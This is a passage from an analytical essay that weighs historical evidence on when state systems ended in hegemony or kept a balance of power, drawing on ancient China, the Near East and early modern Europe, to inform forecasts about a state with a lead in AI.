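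The formula's weakness here is that it treats decades 400 years apart as being as alike as neighbouring ones. In the Near Eastern series, the likeness seems to fade with time. The label stayed the same in 55 of 80 ten-year steps, and Wilkinson calls the current state of the system "an excellent predictor" of its state ten years later, but the great powers of 1500 BC are a poor guide to those of 700 BC. If the likeness fades at a steady rate, the 81 codings are worth about 23 independent ones for estimating how often a single state stood out. By the same method, 300 decades would be worth about 86 instead of 12.

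The higher figure is appropriate for estimating the long-run average of the systems already in the sample. A forecast about a system outside the sample must also account for lasting differences between systems, such as terrain that makes conquest easy in one and hard in another. Six systems provide only six observations of those differences, however long each lasted.

### Galton's problem

Each added system counts as a full extra piece of evidence only if it is independent of the others. Anthropologists call the lack of independence Galton's problem. In 1889 Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across several hundred societies, and the statistician Francis Galton objected that some of them might have copied a custom from their neighbours or inherited it from a common ancestor. Tylor would then have been counting one invention many times. A correspondent quoted on Gelman's statistics blog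 (Gelman 2018) took the objection to an extreme, arguing that a sample of every country in Europe and Africa would be large and would yield many highly significant correlations, but would really be "an N of 2, for all practical purposes".

Empires copied and inherited from one another too. Persia took over the lands that Assyria and Babylon had ruled, and Alexander conquered the whole Persian Empire and kept much of its provincial administration. The Manchus replaced the Ming at Beijing in 1644 with the help of Ming troops who had defected, and they had already forced Korea to pay them the tribute it had paid the Ming. Rulers also inherited methods of control. Tiglath-pileser III, who ruled Assyria in the eighth century BC, built on the precedent of Shalmaneser III a century earlier and turned annexation and mass deportation into a system.

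Chase-Dunn and Zhai give a reason to expect such copying. A state that has to withstand its neighbours' attempts to exploit or conquer it is under pressure to adopt whatever forms of organisation have made those neighbours strong. Rome and Persia are therefore not two independent trials of whether an ancient state could dominate its system.

Ignoring this kind of dependence can produce many false findings, especially about causes. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no causal connection but nearby nations resembled one another. An ordinary regression should find a false relationship about 5% of the time, but it did so up to 77% of the time when the resemblance was strong. When strong resemblance came from shared cultural ancestry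 rather than proximity, the false positive rate was up to 36%. They also reanalysed twelve published correlations about economic development and cultural values, and found that half of the estimates were compatible with no association. A correlation between hegemony and flat terrain or large armies across forty neighbouring and related systems could be spurious for the same reason.

There is no standard correction. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025), a reply to this line of work, warns that controlling for shared ancestry by default can remove a bias, but can also introduce one or make the estimate less precise. The right treatment depends on why the analyst thinks the states resemble each other. Later Chinese dynasties may have reunified the country partly because Qin had shown that unification was possible and left a model for governing a unified state. An analyst who discounted those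 dynasties as copies would better estimate how often a first unification happens, but would lose the evidence that reunification is easier.

### The system that absorbed the others

Systems that copied each other can still be counted separately, but most of the systems in the record eventually merged. Wilkinson lists 18 that certainly or probably had a city of at least 10,000 people and their own network of war and diplomacy. Around 1500 BC the Egyptian and Mesopotamian systems fused to form what he calls the Central system, which then absorbed 14 others, starting with the Aegean. It reached Mexico and the Andes in the sixteenth century, East Asia and Japan in the nineteenth and early twentieth, and southwestern Ethiopia in the 1890s. The only one on the list that it never absorbed was the Mississippian, which collapsed before 1700, perhaps because of epidemics.

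Some systems were not independent when they began, either. Japan's, for example, split off from the East Asian system in the middle of the first millennium AD. The systems of the Americas were the most independent of the rest until the Spanish arrived, but their political records are among the thinnest.

Under these boundaries, *The Balance of Power in World History* contains fewer than eight independent cases, although it has eight case studies. The studies of Assyria and of the Greek cities and Persia, along with two on Rome, all fall within the Central system. The studies of ancient China and of East Asia after 1300 cover two periods of the East Asian system. The other two cover India and the Americas. Kaufman and colleagues can reasonably reply that the Near East in 700 BC and the Mediterranean in 200 BC had different leading states and different geography, so they count for more than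 one case, though still for less than two systems that had no contact.

Modern Europe and today's global system are also part of the Central system. An analyst who contrasts Assyria's success with Napoleon's failure is comparing two periods in one system's history, about 2,500 years apart.

*Power and Size* (Chase-Dunn and Inoue, 2017) uses a similar scheme with five networks, centred on Mesopotamia, Egypt, South Asia, East Asia and the expanding Central system. It dates the merger of Egypt and Mesopotamia to 1500 BC and the absorption of Europe to 500 BC, South Asia to AD 1000 and East Asia to 1830. Even before the last merger, the Mongol Empire was a major power in both the East Asian and Central systems, so recording its dominance in each would count the same conquests twice.

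Chase-Dunn and Inoue found no long-term trend in power concentration, measured by each system's position on Wilkinson's scale from no great power to universal empire. This gives forecasters some justification for pooling early and late centuries from these networks, because dominance was not becoming steadily more or less common within them. It also counts against the old idea that state systems tend to become more centralised as they age, until one empire rules everything.

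The finding supports little more than that. The codings used for the Central system stop at 700 BC, so they leave out Rome, the caliphates, modern Europe and the period of American primacy. An average level can also hide changes in how a system behaves. The arrangement of power changed 17 times in the first half of the Near Eastern series and 8 times in the second, and Wilkinson concluded that the system had become more stable.

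States also became larger and fewer over the long term, while leading powers repeatedly rose and fell, according to Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues in *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*. Egypt at its height ruled about 0.8 million square kilometres, roughly the same as the earlier Akkadian Empire of Mesopotamia, and Assyria later ruled twice as much. A state could therefore control far more land than any predecessor without its system becoming more concentrated, if the system and the other states had grown too.

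Measured territory offers only a limited check on labels that depend on one scholar's reading of the histories. Chase-Dunn and Inoue compared the two and, after removing the effect of time, found correlations ranging from 0.19 in South Asia to 0.49 in East Asia. The agreement is only moderate, partly because the size of the largest state does not show how large its rivals were. The early territorial figures are also weak, since about 83% of those for Mesopotamian empires are estimates interpolated between dates for which evidence exists.

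### What the record leaves out

Selection can bias an estimate, whereas a small and dependent sample only makes it uncertain. At least three kinds of selection affect the count of hegemonies, and they don't all bias it in the same direction.

Empires leave more records than the states they fail to conquer. Wilkinson says his Near Eastern sources are most detailed when they come from "boastful victors and conquerors" such as Ramses II of Egypt. States that stop appearing in the records drop out of his codings. Elam, in what is now southwestern Iran, is missing from the records for about 300 years, which he treats as a collapse. If Elam was still powerful in those centuries but left no surviving texts, his codings include too few great powers and overstate the leading state's dominance.

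Missing evidence sometimes leads us to undercount periods of dominance. Wilkinson began his East Asian series in 1025 BC because he could not date the earlier Xia and Shang periods securely, but he thought the system was probably hegemonic for much of the Xia and clearly so under the late Shang. On balance, though, we probably overcount hegemonies, because royal boasts survive and the neighbours who ignored them seldom left their own accounts.

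The boundaries historians draw probably inflate it too. It is natural to outline a system around the area an empire came to rule and to leave out distant states it never reached. The last entry in the East Asian series shows how much the outline can matter. By 1850, wars and diplomacy with Britain and France had drawn Burma and Vietnam into the Central system. China's government had weakened and the Taiping Rebellion was just beginning, yet Wilkinson changed the label from unipolar to hegemonic because the remaining system was smaller.

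The number of cases also depends on where each system's boundaries are drawn. Wilkinson's Indian series runs to 1800, but Chase-Dunn and Inoue, relying on an earlier work of his, end the separate South Asian system around 1000, when Mahmud of Ghazni's invasions tied it permanently to the states further west. Eight centuries of Indian history therefore count either as part of an independent system or as part of the Central one.

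The disappearance of absorbed systems probably biases the count the other way. Spain brought two systems under foreign rule when it conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, but a tally of polarity within each system ends at that point and has no label for conquest from outside. Much the same is true of several African systems on Wilkinson's list. An estimate of how often states fell under the control of a stronger power should include these conquests, and leaving them out makes dominance look rarer than it was.

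Survivorship may also lead historians to underestimate how common dominance is. If rivalry between neighbouring states pushed them to improve their ships and weapons and to expand overseas, then a system that stayed divided was more likely to absorb others than to be absorbed. Historians live in the Central system and know it best, so they may overestimate how normal a lasting balance is. Nobody has measured any of these biases, so there is no basis for assuming that they cancel out.

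### What a few cases can still establish

Most of these problems affect estimates of frequency. They weaken Kaufman and colleagues' refutation of the claim that balancing always succeeds much less. That refutation holds even if Assyria, Persia and Rome learned from one another, or if historians have overlooked a dozen systems that stayed balanced.

A few well-documented cases can also reveal a causal mechanism. Wilkinson examined how other states responded to thirteen changes in the Near Eastern distribution of power. When a state rose, its neighbours often submitted to it or fought it separately. Coalitions against the leader sometimes formed, but usually late, and they always failed. Assyria, for example, defeated its opponents in the ninth century BC and lost its pre-eminence only after a civil war broke out in the 820s. Balance returned repeatedly because the leading state fell into civil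 war or turned inward.

This one system shows that balance can return without successful balancing, but not how often that happens elsewhere. A tally of outcomes would never reveal this possibility, and historians can now look for it in other periods. The case also helps forecasters separate two questions that are easy to confuse: whether rivals could stop a state with a lead in AI, and whether that state could hold together once it had won.

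The evidence for this mechanism is also subject to selection. Victors' monuments record the coalitions they defeated, but a coalition strong enough to deter an attack would have left no battle for a king to commemorate, so some successful balancing may be missing from the record.

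## Which conditions separated hegemony from balance in the past?

A frequency carries over to a new case only if the conditions that produced it do. As an invented example, suppose bids for hegemony succeed 60% of the time where conquered land makes the conqueror stronger, and 10% of the time where it doesn't. If conquest paid in 80% of past cases, the overall success rate is

(0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 50%.

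No case in this record had a 50% chance. In a world where conquest is unprofitable, the chance is 10%, however common success used to be. Looking for past cases with the same causes at work may therefore be safer than asking whether the present resembles Rome or modern Europe as a whole. The political scientist Jørgen Møller has criticised colleagues for skipping this step. He argues in the *Online Appendix to "Reading History Forward"* that statistical studies of the period after 1945 generalised their findings without recognising the conditions those findings depend on, which is a form of selection bias.

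The causes are hard to separate because scholars have to learn them from the same few dozen systems, and several causes usually changed together. But historians can often find out whether a coalition formed, who left it and what they received for leaving.

### The candidate causes

Kaufman and colleagues set out the main candidate conditions in the introduction to their 2007 volume, most of them as hypotheses for the case studies to assess. They sort these conditions into a "logic of balancing" and a "logic of domination", a division they take from Victoria Hui, who wrote the volume's chapter on ancient China.

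Several of the candidate conditions concern the difficulty of cooperating. If a coalition stops a potential hegemon, every threatened state benefits, including those that did not fight. Each state therefore has a reason to leave the fighting to others, especially if it is far from the danger. States on the front line may instead bandwagon, or side with the potential hegemon. When several states are expanding at once, it may also be unclear which to oppose, because an alliance that defeats the strongest can make it easier for another to dominate.

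A potential hegemon can make cooperation even harder by dividing its opponents. It can offer one opponent a share of another's land, or bribe officials inside an enemy state. Kaufman and colleagues note that Thucydides, the Greek historian of the fifth century BC, often mentions cities that fell through treachery.

Copying the leader's methods, as Waltz expected threatened states to do, can also fail, even when a government knows exactly what it needs to copy. Reforms that strengthen the state usually take something away from powerful people inside it, such as nobles who monopolise high office, and those people resist.

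Administrative capacity affects how much a state can raise from its own population and how much conquered land it can hold. Kaufman, one of the volume's editors, had developed this idea earlier in *The fragmentation and consolidation of international systems* (1997). Empires grow larger and last longer when their rulers find better ways of governing them, and faster communications extend the area they can control. If so, a new administrative technique can quickly upset a long-standing balance.

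Another possible condition is that conquest adds to the conqueror's power. Each victory makes the next one easier if the conquered province supplies more taxes and recruits than its garrison consumes, but expansion weakens the state if the province supplies less. Kaufman and colleagues expect hegemony to be more likely where gains accumulate, and they note that ancient empires differed a good deal in how well they turned conquests into strength.

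Strong local identities should make hegemony less likely, because people attached to their own state or city are more likely to rebel against a foreign ruler. The editors give little weight to economic motives. They reason that resources were always worth having but rulers could not always conquer them, and that a constant motive can't explain why only some systems ended in hegemony.

They also place geography among the less important factors, since it had "no consistent effect in our cases". The Aegean and the Hellespont hindered Persia's expansion into Greece, but the Romans used the whole Mediterranean as a transport route. Mountains may have kept the Greeks divided, yet the Medes united mountainous Iran. Independent city-states flourished both in the hills of Greece and on the plains of Sumer.

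### How Qin overcame the balance

Several of these causes worked together in ancient China. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) compares the Chinese system of 656–221 BC with the European system of 1495–1815, and Hui expanded the comparison into a book in 2005. Both systems had frequent wars, territorial states and shifting alliances, but only the Chinese system ended in a universal empire.

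For a long time the Chinese system behaved much as Waltz would predict. An alliance led by the state of Qi stopped the southern kingdom of Chu in 656 BC, and Jin stopped it again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 but overextended itself, and its neighbour Yue conquered it in 473. In the following century Wei tried to subjugate its neighbours until Qi defeated it. A forecaster in 340 BC could have pointed to more than three centuries in which every bid for domination had failed, about as long as Europe's record from 1495 to the defeat of Napoleon.

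Qin seemed unlikely to break the pattern, because it lay at the western edge of the system and had lost valuable territory to Wei between 419 and 385 BC. From 356 BC its rulers carried out what Hui calls self-strengthening reforms, which raised armies and revenue by improving the state's own administration. Much of the programme came from Wei. Qin removed the nobility from government and appointed officials on merit. It set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages that reached down to individual households. It gave land to registered men and taxed them heavily, at nearly two-thirds of household output by one historian's estimate. It conscripted the male population, rewarded soldiers with land and honours for victories, and punished desertion with torture or death.

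Hui counted the wars that involved at least one great power. From 656 to 357 BC, Qin started 11 of 161, or 7%. From 356 to 221 BC, it started 51 of 95, or 54%, and it won 47 of those 51. It dealt with the difficulty of fighting far from home by taking nearby land first and using it as a base for the next campaign.

The other states had ample warning, but alliances responded to only eight of Qin's 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that won did not do enough damage to stop its rise. Its six rivals also attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars. Until the 280s BC, Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin, and Qin stood out as the main threat only after an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC. By then all the others except Zhao had suffered severe defeats, which left them least able to reform when they had the strongest motive to do so.

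Qin's diplomacy was exceptionally deceitful. In 341 BC its commander invited his counterpart from Wei to peace talks and took him prisoner. In 312 Qin promised Chu 600 *li* of territory if it would abandon its alliance with Qi, and then handed over six. Chu's furious king attacked without adequate preparation and lost, and Qi did not help him. In 247 an alliance under a general from Wei drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance collapsed.

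Qin's armies killed defeated soldiers in huge numbers so that the losing states could not recover. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and between 230 and 221 it conquered the remaining six states one at a time. It could absorb them whole partly because they had centralised governments, which it turned into prefectures and counties.

Hui's war counts are good evidence that balancing failed because the threatened states did not cooperate. The evidence that deceit was essential is weaker, because many of the best stories come from writers who worked after Qin fell and had little reason to flatter it. Hui thinks it unlikely that Qin could have won without such tactics, but a single case cannot test this. The claim about reform is also hard to test. Qin's rivals had tried parts of the same programme, so Hui's explanation depends on Qin having been more thorough, and it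 is hard to judge thoroughness without being influenced by who won.

### Why Europe's rulers did otherwise

The French and Habsburg rulers who competed for supremacy in early modern Europe wanted large armies too, but they mostly hired mercenaries through military contractors. To raise money, they borrowed against future taxes and sold public offices. These methods, which Hui calls "self-weakening expedients", produced men or money quickly but left the state weaker afterwards. Lenders did not trust kings to repay them, so they demanded control of tax revenues for years ahead. People who had bought offices kept part of the revenue they handled. When the money ran out, mercenaries mutinied and contractors surrendered to the enemy.

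France could have taken another path. Near the end of the Hundred Years' War, Charles VII created a standing cavalry force and sharply raised taxes. But he also kept mercenaries in the infantry and went on selling offices, and his successors relied on these easier methods when they invaded Italy in 1494. Changing course became harder every year, because the crown would have had to compensate the owners of any offices it abolished and repay its loans. France's rivals then adopted the same methods. Competition thus spread methods that crippled everyone who used them, whereas theories of balancing usually assume that it spreads the methods that work best. Neither side could defeat the other decisively, so wars tended to end with borders close to where they had started.

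Prussia and Russia strengthened their administrations in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and revolutionary France went much further by introducing universal conscription, national taxation and promotion by merit. By 1810 Napoleon was close to dominating the continent. Hui gives several reasons why he failed where Qin had succeeded. France's innovations were so sudden that they alarmed other states, whereas Qin had improved gradually on familiar methods. Many of the countries Napoleon conquered had weak administrations that he could not simply take over. Britain's sound public credit also let it pay France's allies to change sides.

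Napoleon also needed those allies. They supplied about half of the 600,000 troops he took into Russia in 1812. Qin is said to have raised 600,000 troops against Chu from its own population. Yet France had perhaps 25 million people, while all the Warring States together had about 20 million. Dependence on allies limited how harshly France could treat a defeated enemy. Prussia and Austria survived their defeats, rebuilt their armies and joined the coalition against France.

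Hui concludes that Europe's balance was contingent. If that is right, Europe's long run of failed bids is a poor guide to a system of efficient modern states, because for most of that period no state could conquer the rest. But states with conscription, heavy taxation and modern industry fought the two world wars, and those wars didn't end in hegemony either. Hui argues that the Axis powers failed in the Second World War because their opponents had become stronger too. Reform therefore favours domination only when one state gets well ahead of the others, and we can't tell from Hui's two cases how far ahead is enough.

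### Medieval institutions and the end of Rome

The article does not explain why European rulers depended so heavily on contractors and creditors. Møller's book *Why Europe?* starts from the break between religious and secular power in the eleventh century. After that break, kings and emperors faced opposition from townsmen, nobles and Catholic clergy at home as well as from other rulers abroad. Møller's essay *The Medieval Roots of Democracy* adds that strong institutions for constraining rulers already existed when large-scale state-building began, after the military revolution of the sixteenth century.

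This fits Hui's account well. A king who can't tax or conscript without the consent of powerful groups has good reason to borrow and to hire soldiers. But the institutions that gave those groups a say could also make a state stronger, as Møller recognises, because rulers could exercise their authority through them. Britain borrowed cheaply partly because its creditors trusted Parliament more than they would have trusted a king. Constraints on rulers may thus have held back would-be conquerors in one country and helped another pay for the coalitions against them.

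The historian Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) looks back further, to the fall of Rome, and treats the Roman Empire as an exception that Europe never repeated. The kingdoms that replaced it gradually lost the ability to register and tax their populations, while the regimes that fought over northern China after the Han dynasty preserved or rebuilt that ability. Medieval Europe therefore contained "multiple states that did not dramatically differ in terms of capabilities" (Scheidel, quoted in Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, 2023). Scheidel and Hui disagree about when the decisive divergence happened, but both give a large role to the state's power to tax.

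### A simulation with only geography in it

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested a different explanation, which the geographer Jared Diamond made famous in 1997. Diamond argued that mountains, forests and an indented coastline kept Europe divided, while China's geography favoured unity. Critics replied that China is more mountainous than Europe. Even in China's traditional farming regions, more than 33% of the land is above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% in Europe.

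The economists divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, or about a day's walk. They gave every hexagon a value for ruggedness, temperature and the calories its best local cereal could produce. The simulation starts in 1000 BC with each hexagon as an independent state and runs for 500 rounds of five years, to AD 1500. In each round, productive hexagons are more likely to have a border conflict, and the winner of a conflict annexes one hexagon. Hexagons on a state's border also sometimes break away during a round.

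The outcome of a war depends on the total farm output of each state and on the terrain. If state *i* has output Yᵢ and its enemy has Yⱼ, the chance that *i* wins is

Yᵢ / [(Yᵢ + Yⱼ)(1 + d)],

where d measures how difficult the terrain and climate are in the worse of the two hexagons. A state with three times its enemy's output has a 75% chance of winning on an easy plain, where d is zero. In very rugged country, where d is 2, its chance falls to 25%. The weaker side's chance is then about 8%, and two wars in three end without a winner.

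To measure unification, the economists squared each state's share of a region's hexagons and added up the results. The index is 1 if one state holds the whole region and 0.2 if five equal states divide it. Averaged over 30 runs, China's index passed 0.5 after about 300 rounds and approached 1 by the end, while Europe's was still about 0.2.

The economists then removed parts of the geography from the model to see which mattered. When they made farm productivity equal everywhere, the results hardly changed. When they instead removed the obstacles from terrain, climate and sea, Europe still unified later than China, though it caught up within a few centuries. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when both the obstacles and the differences in productivity were gone, so in the model either one is enough to produce the contrast. China had a large, fertile and mostly flat core in the north,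 close to other productive plains, while Europe's good land lay in several separate areas of similar size.

The result held when the economists changed the data on farmland and the rules for starting wars, and when they added rivers, grassland nomads and disease. But the model does less well on some historical details. In the basic version, every unification of China began on one of three plains in the centre and east. Qin came from the Guanzhong Plain in the north-west, which produced a unifier only after the economists added the effects of the steppe and of the region's soil. The average run also ends with China almost permanently united, whereas by the economists' own figures China was united for 54% of the 2,132 years between Qin's victory and 1911. Elsewhere, the model produces nothing like the Mongol Empire and doesn't reproduce the slow growth of state systems in Africa and the Americas.

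### Why the two studies disagree about geography

Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found a large one, partly because they examined different features. In their 2007 volume, Kaufman and colleagues looked at the effects of particular seas and mountain ranges, whereas the simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues depends on how obstacles and good farmland are arranged across a whole region. Counting mountains would suggest that China, rather than Europe, should have been divided. Hui rejects geography for much the same reason as Kaufman and colleagues, arguing that large rivers and mountain ranges also separated the Warring States. One answer, based on the simulation, is that those barriers mostly left the northern core intact.

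The studies also measure different outcomes. The simulation's index rises only when a state annexes land, so a hegemon that controlled its neighbours' foreign policy without taking their land would not affect it. The simulation is therefore better evidence about universal empire than about hegemony, and a condition could matter a great deal for one and little for the other.

The model also keeps military technology the same for 2,500 years and gives every state equal skill, so geography is the only lasting difference between regions. The 2007 volume compares states with very different ships, roads and armies. A strait that stopped Persia could carry Roman troops, so the effect of water will look inconsistent across those cases even if it was strong in each. The two findings are compatible if geography matters a great deal for states with similar technology and the direction of its effect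 changes with the technology.

The economists and Hui can't both be right about balancing in China. The economists' simulation leaves out alliances because modelling strategic behaviour would have taken too much computation. They conjecture that alliances would strengthen their result, and that balancing was probably never workable in China because the north was bound to produce a state too strong to resist. Hui's chronology counts against this. From 656 BC, alliances and rival powers frustrated one bid for dominance after another, and in 247 BC, when Qin already held about half the system, a coalition still defeated it in battle. Geography may have made a unified China likely in the long run, but it doesn't explain why the coalitions against Qin were so few or fell apart so easily.

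The simulation shows that geography could have produced the contrast between China and Europe without Qin's reforms or Europe's medieval institutions. It doesn't show that geography did, and two regions are too few to separate the explanations cleanly, so the evidence ratings in the table below are rough judgements. The last column matters to forecasters because some conditions, like the true balance between Qin and Qi before 284 BC, are much clearer in hindsight.

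| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of the evidence | Can we observe it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened states leave balancing to others | Towards hegemony | Fairly strong. Alliances answered only eight of Qin's 51 wars, and coalitions in the ancient Near East usually formed late | Partly. Treaties and military budgets are public, but willingness to fight is not |
| The leader divides its opponents | Towards hegemony | Moderate. The Chinese case is detailed, but some of the stories are doubtful | Partly. Secret offers and bribes may come to light too late |
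| Rivals can't copy the leader's reforms | Towards hegemony | Moderate. Qin's rivals fell behind, but later European states did catch up with reformers | Partly. Adoption is visible sooner than results |
| The leader has much greater administrative capacity | Towards hegemony | Moderate. It helps to explain Qin's success and the failures of early modern France and the Habsburgs | Mostly, through tax revenue and the ability to carry out large programmes |
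| Conquest adds to the conqueror's power | Towards hegemony | Moderate for agricultural societies, disputed for modern ones | Poorly, without a recent conquest to study |
| The leader uses deceit and mass killing | Towards hegemony | Weak. It rests mainly on Qin | Hardly at all in advance |
| Strong groups at home constrain rulers | Mostly towards balance | Weak to moderate. The evidence is European, and constraints also helped Britain to borrow | Yes, though their strength in a crisis is uncertain |
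| The system has one dominant, productive core | Towards universal empire | Moderate for China and Europe before 1500, weak elsewhere | Yes, but farmland is a poor measure of a modern state's power |
| People have strong local identities | Towards balance | Weak. The 2007 introduction proposes it as a hypothesis | Partly, through surveys and past resistance to foreign rule |

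## Is a single world system comparable to regional ones?

All of these conditions come from the history of regional systems, where horsemen, a fleet or a larger kingdom could arrive from beyond the area in which the local states fought one another. The present system covers the globe, so no new power can arrive from outside it. It is also young, and it is the only global system so far. No state has controlled it since it absorbed East Asia, which Chase-Dunn and Inoue date to 1830.

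The absence of a global hegemony since 1830 is weaker evidence against a future one than it may seem. If the annual chance has been constant over those 196 years, the 95% interval for the chance in any 20-year period runs from zero to about 31%. Counting only the years since 1945 raises the upper limit to about 60%. A forecaster who wants a narrower range has to use evidence from regional systems, and then work out how much each system's neighbours affected its outcome.

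### A system with no outside

The historian Ludwig Dehio suggested in Germany just after the Second World War, long before the 2007 volume, that newcomers from the edges had saved Europe's balance. The Ottoman Empire tied down the Habsburg emperor Charles V in the sixteenth century. England and the Dutch Republic used the profits of overseas trade to fight Louis XIV. Britain and Russia did the most to defeat Napoleon, and the Soviet Union and the United States did the most to defeat Hitler. By then these two were far stronger than the states they had rescued, and they divided Europe between them.

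If Dehio was right, Europe's record makes a closed system look safer than it is, because no outside power could help stop a state that had come close to dominating the world.

But outsiders destroyed balances too. The five main states of Italy kept a rough balance among themselves for forty years after 1454. Then France invaded in 1494, Spain followed, and by 1559 Spain dominated the peninsula. Many of the largest empires also began on the margins of an older and richer region. Chase-Dunn and Inoue study "upsweeps", in which the largest state or city in a system reaches a peak more than a third above the average of the previous three peaks. They had earlier identified 22 upsweeps for states and 18 for cities, and they link about half of them to "marcher states", conquerors from outside the core. An upsweep measures size rather than control over other states, so their finding is only a rough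 guide to who builds hegemonies.

A single world system has no outsiders to stop a core state's bid for hegemony or to win hegemony themselves, so it could produce either more or fewer hegemonies than regional systems did. In an invented example, core states and outsiders each make 20 bids for hegemony across a group of regional systems. Five core bids and ten outside bids succeed, which gives 15 hegemonies. Without outsiders, the ten outside successes disappear, but some core bids that outsiders had stopped now succeed. With five of those, the total falls to 10, and with twelve it rises to 17. Nobody has counted such cases carefully enough to say which total is closer to the truth.

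States at the margins of a system are still members of it. Qin, for example, lay at the western edge of the Chinese system but had belonged to it for centuries. A global system has no outside, but it still has poor or peripheral members that can grow quickly. China was one of the poorer countries in the world in 1980 and is now the main rival of the United States. The global system can therefore still produce new powers that oppose or replace a leading state.

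Closure may matter more for how long a hegemony would last. Arab armies destroyed the Persian Empire in the seventh century, and the Mongols completed their conquest of Song China in 1279. A state that controlled the whole world could not be conquered from outside, which is one of the common ways empires ended. It could still break up from within, as leading states in the ancient Near East repeatedly did.

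### Distance and water

A global system is also much larger than any regional one, which should make it harder to control. In every kind of state, according to Chase-Dunn and Inoue, the ability to extract taxes and tribute falls with distance from the centre. The economist Kenneth Boulding called the equivalent decline in military power the "loss-of-strength gradient". A simple version is

strength at distance d = S × (1 − r)^d,

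where S is a state's strength at home, d is the distance in thousands of kilometres and r is the share of its strength that it loses over each thousand.

Washington and Beijing are about 11,100 kilometres apart. If a state loses 10% of its strength with every 1,000 kilometres, it needs to be about 3.2 times as strong as its opponent to match it on the opponent's own ground. If better technology cuts the loss to 5%, it needs to be only about 1.8 times as strong. These rates are invented, but they show that a state can extend its reach either by growing stronger or by losing less strength over distance. A lead in AI could allow either. Distance would hardly weaken an attack on another country's computer networks, though it would still make an occupying army expensive to supply.

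The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks oceans are a much greater obstacle than distance alone. In a 2001 book, he argued that the "stopping power of water" prevents any state from conquering the world unless it first gains clear nuclear superiority. Conquest depends mainly on armies, and an army is at its weakest when it has to land from ships on a coast defended by a great power. The Normandy landings of 1944 succeeded, but most of the German army was then fighting the Soviet Union. On Mearsheimer's view, a state can realistically hope to dominate only its own region, as the United States dominates the Americas.

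The Mediterranean did not stop Rome, as Kaufman and colleagues point out, and the Atlantic did not protect the Aztecs or the Incas from Spain. Both cases are consistent with Mearsheimer's narrower claim about landings against a great power. Rome could move troops and grain freely across the Mediterranean because it had first beaten Carthage at sea, and shipping them cost far less than moving them by road. The Aztecs and Incas had no ocean-going ships, guns or immunity to European diseases. Water therefore protects a state that can contest a landing, but helps the attacker if the defender can't. A large enough lead in AI might leave even a great power unable to contest a landing, so the oceans make global conquest harder but don't rule it out.

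### Land powers and sea powers

States might also resist forms of leadership other than conquest. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared coalitions against Europe's leading power with coalitions against the world's leading sea power over the last five centuries, to see whether great powers formed more and larger alliances against the leader when power was more concentrated. Great powers often formed such alliances in Europe. They did so much less often in the global maritime system, where higher concentrations of power went with fewer and smaller coalitions. They also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it.

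Even in Europe, great powers did not oppose every leader. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, an earlier conference paper by Levy and Thompson (2007), reported that they had systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony, but not against weaker leading land powers.

*Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a blog post, reproduces a long extract from the 2010 article that gives the explanation. States care most about their territory and their form of government. A large army next door can seize their territory and overthrow their government, while a navy mostly protects trade. Sea powers have smaller armies and less reason to invade. They also tend to have the largest economies, so other states profit from their markets or seek their help against a stronger neighbour. The article quotes the British writer Norman Angell, who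 explained in 1915 that the world feared German militarism more than British "marinism" because the latter "does not encroach on social and political freedom".

Many people in India or China would have disagreed with Angell. Britain ruled India and twice fought China to open its markets, and no coalition of great powers formed to prevent either. Levy and Thompson explain how great powers treat one another, so their findings are compatible with a leading sea power dominating much of the world's population. A state with a lead in AI might likewise gain control over many weaker countries before any great power felt threatened enough to resist.

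The maritime evidence is also limited, even though it covers five centuries, because very few states led at sea in that time. The extract names the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Britain did face a coalition during the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought it and Russia organised a league of neutral states to resist British searches of their ships. Levy and Thompson warned in 2007 that the arrangements behind their findings were "probably not generalizable to other systems".

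States can balance against a rival by building up their own strength as well as by forming alliances. *Grand Strategy* (2024), a Defense Priorities primer, calls these internal and external balancing. The think tank favours a more restrained American foreign policy. From 1898, Germany balanced internally by building a battle fleet aimed largely at Britain. A count of coalitions would leave out that effort, although it was one of the most important responses to British sea power.

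### Which would an AI leader resemble?

A state that sold AI services abroad would look much like a sea power. Other countries would gain from using its systems and lose from being cut off. It would not need to station troops in those countries, and it could write the technical standards and trade rules that others followed. Levy and Thompson's findings suggest that such a state would attract partners, and that a larger lead might attract more.

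The comparison changes if the lead allows the state to disable another country's defences, sabotage its economy or bring down its government. Levy and Thompson expect states to balance against threats to their territory and constitution, and armies are the usual source of those threats. A state leading in AI could pose them without an army on anyone's border. Its rivals would then have the same reason to unite that France's neighbours had in 1810.

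Rivals might have trouble seeing which kind of leader they faced. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) found that states that invest heavily in sea power project force over greater distances and gain diplomatic recognition, but are also more likely to start disputes. Part of their explanation is that ships are mobile and sometimes hidden, so other governments misjudge the local balance of power and how much the naval power cares about the issue. Software is easier to hide than a ship, so rivals could underestimate an AI leader and fail to balance against it, or overestimate it and attack.

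If great powers unite only once hegemony is close, and an AI leader resembles a sea power until late in its rise, a coalition against it may also form too late to be effective. Delay is less of a problem for internal balancing, because a rival that is already building its own AI for commercial reasons can start to catch up before it recognises a threat.

### The United States after 1991

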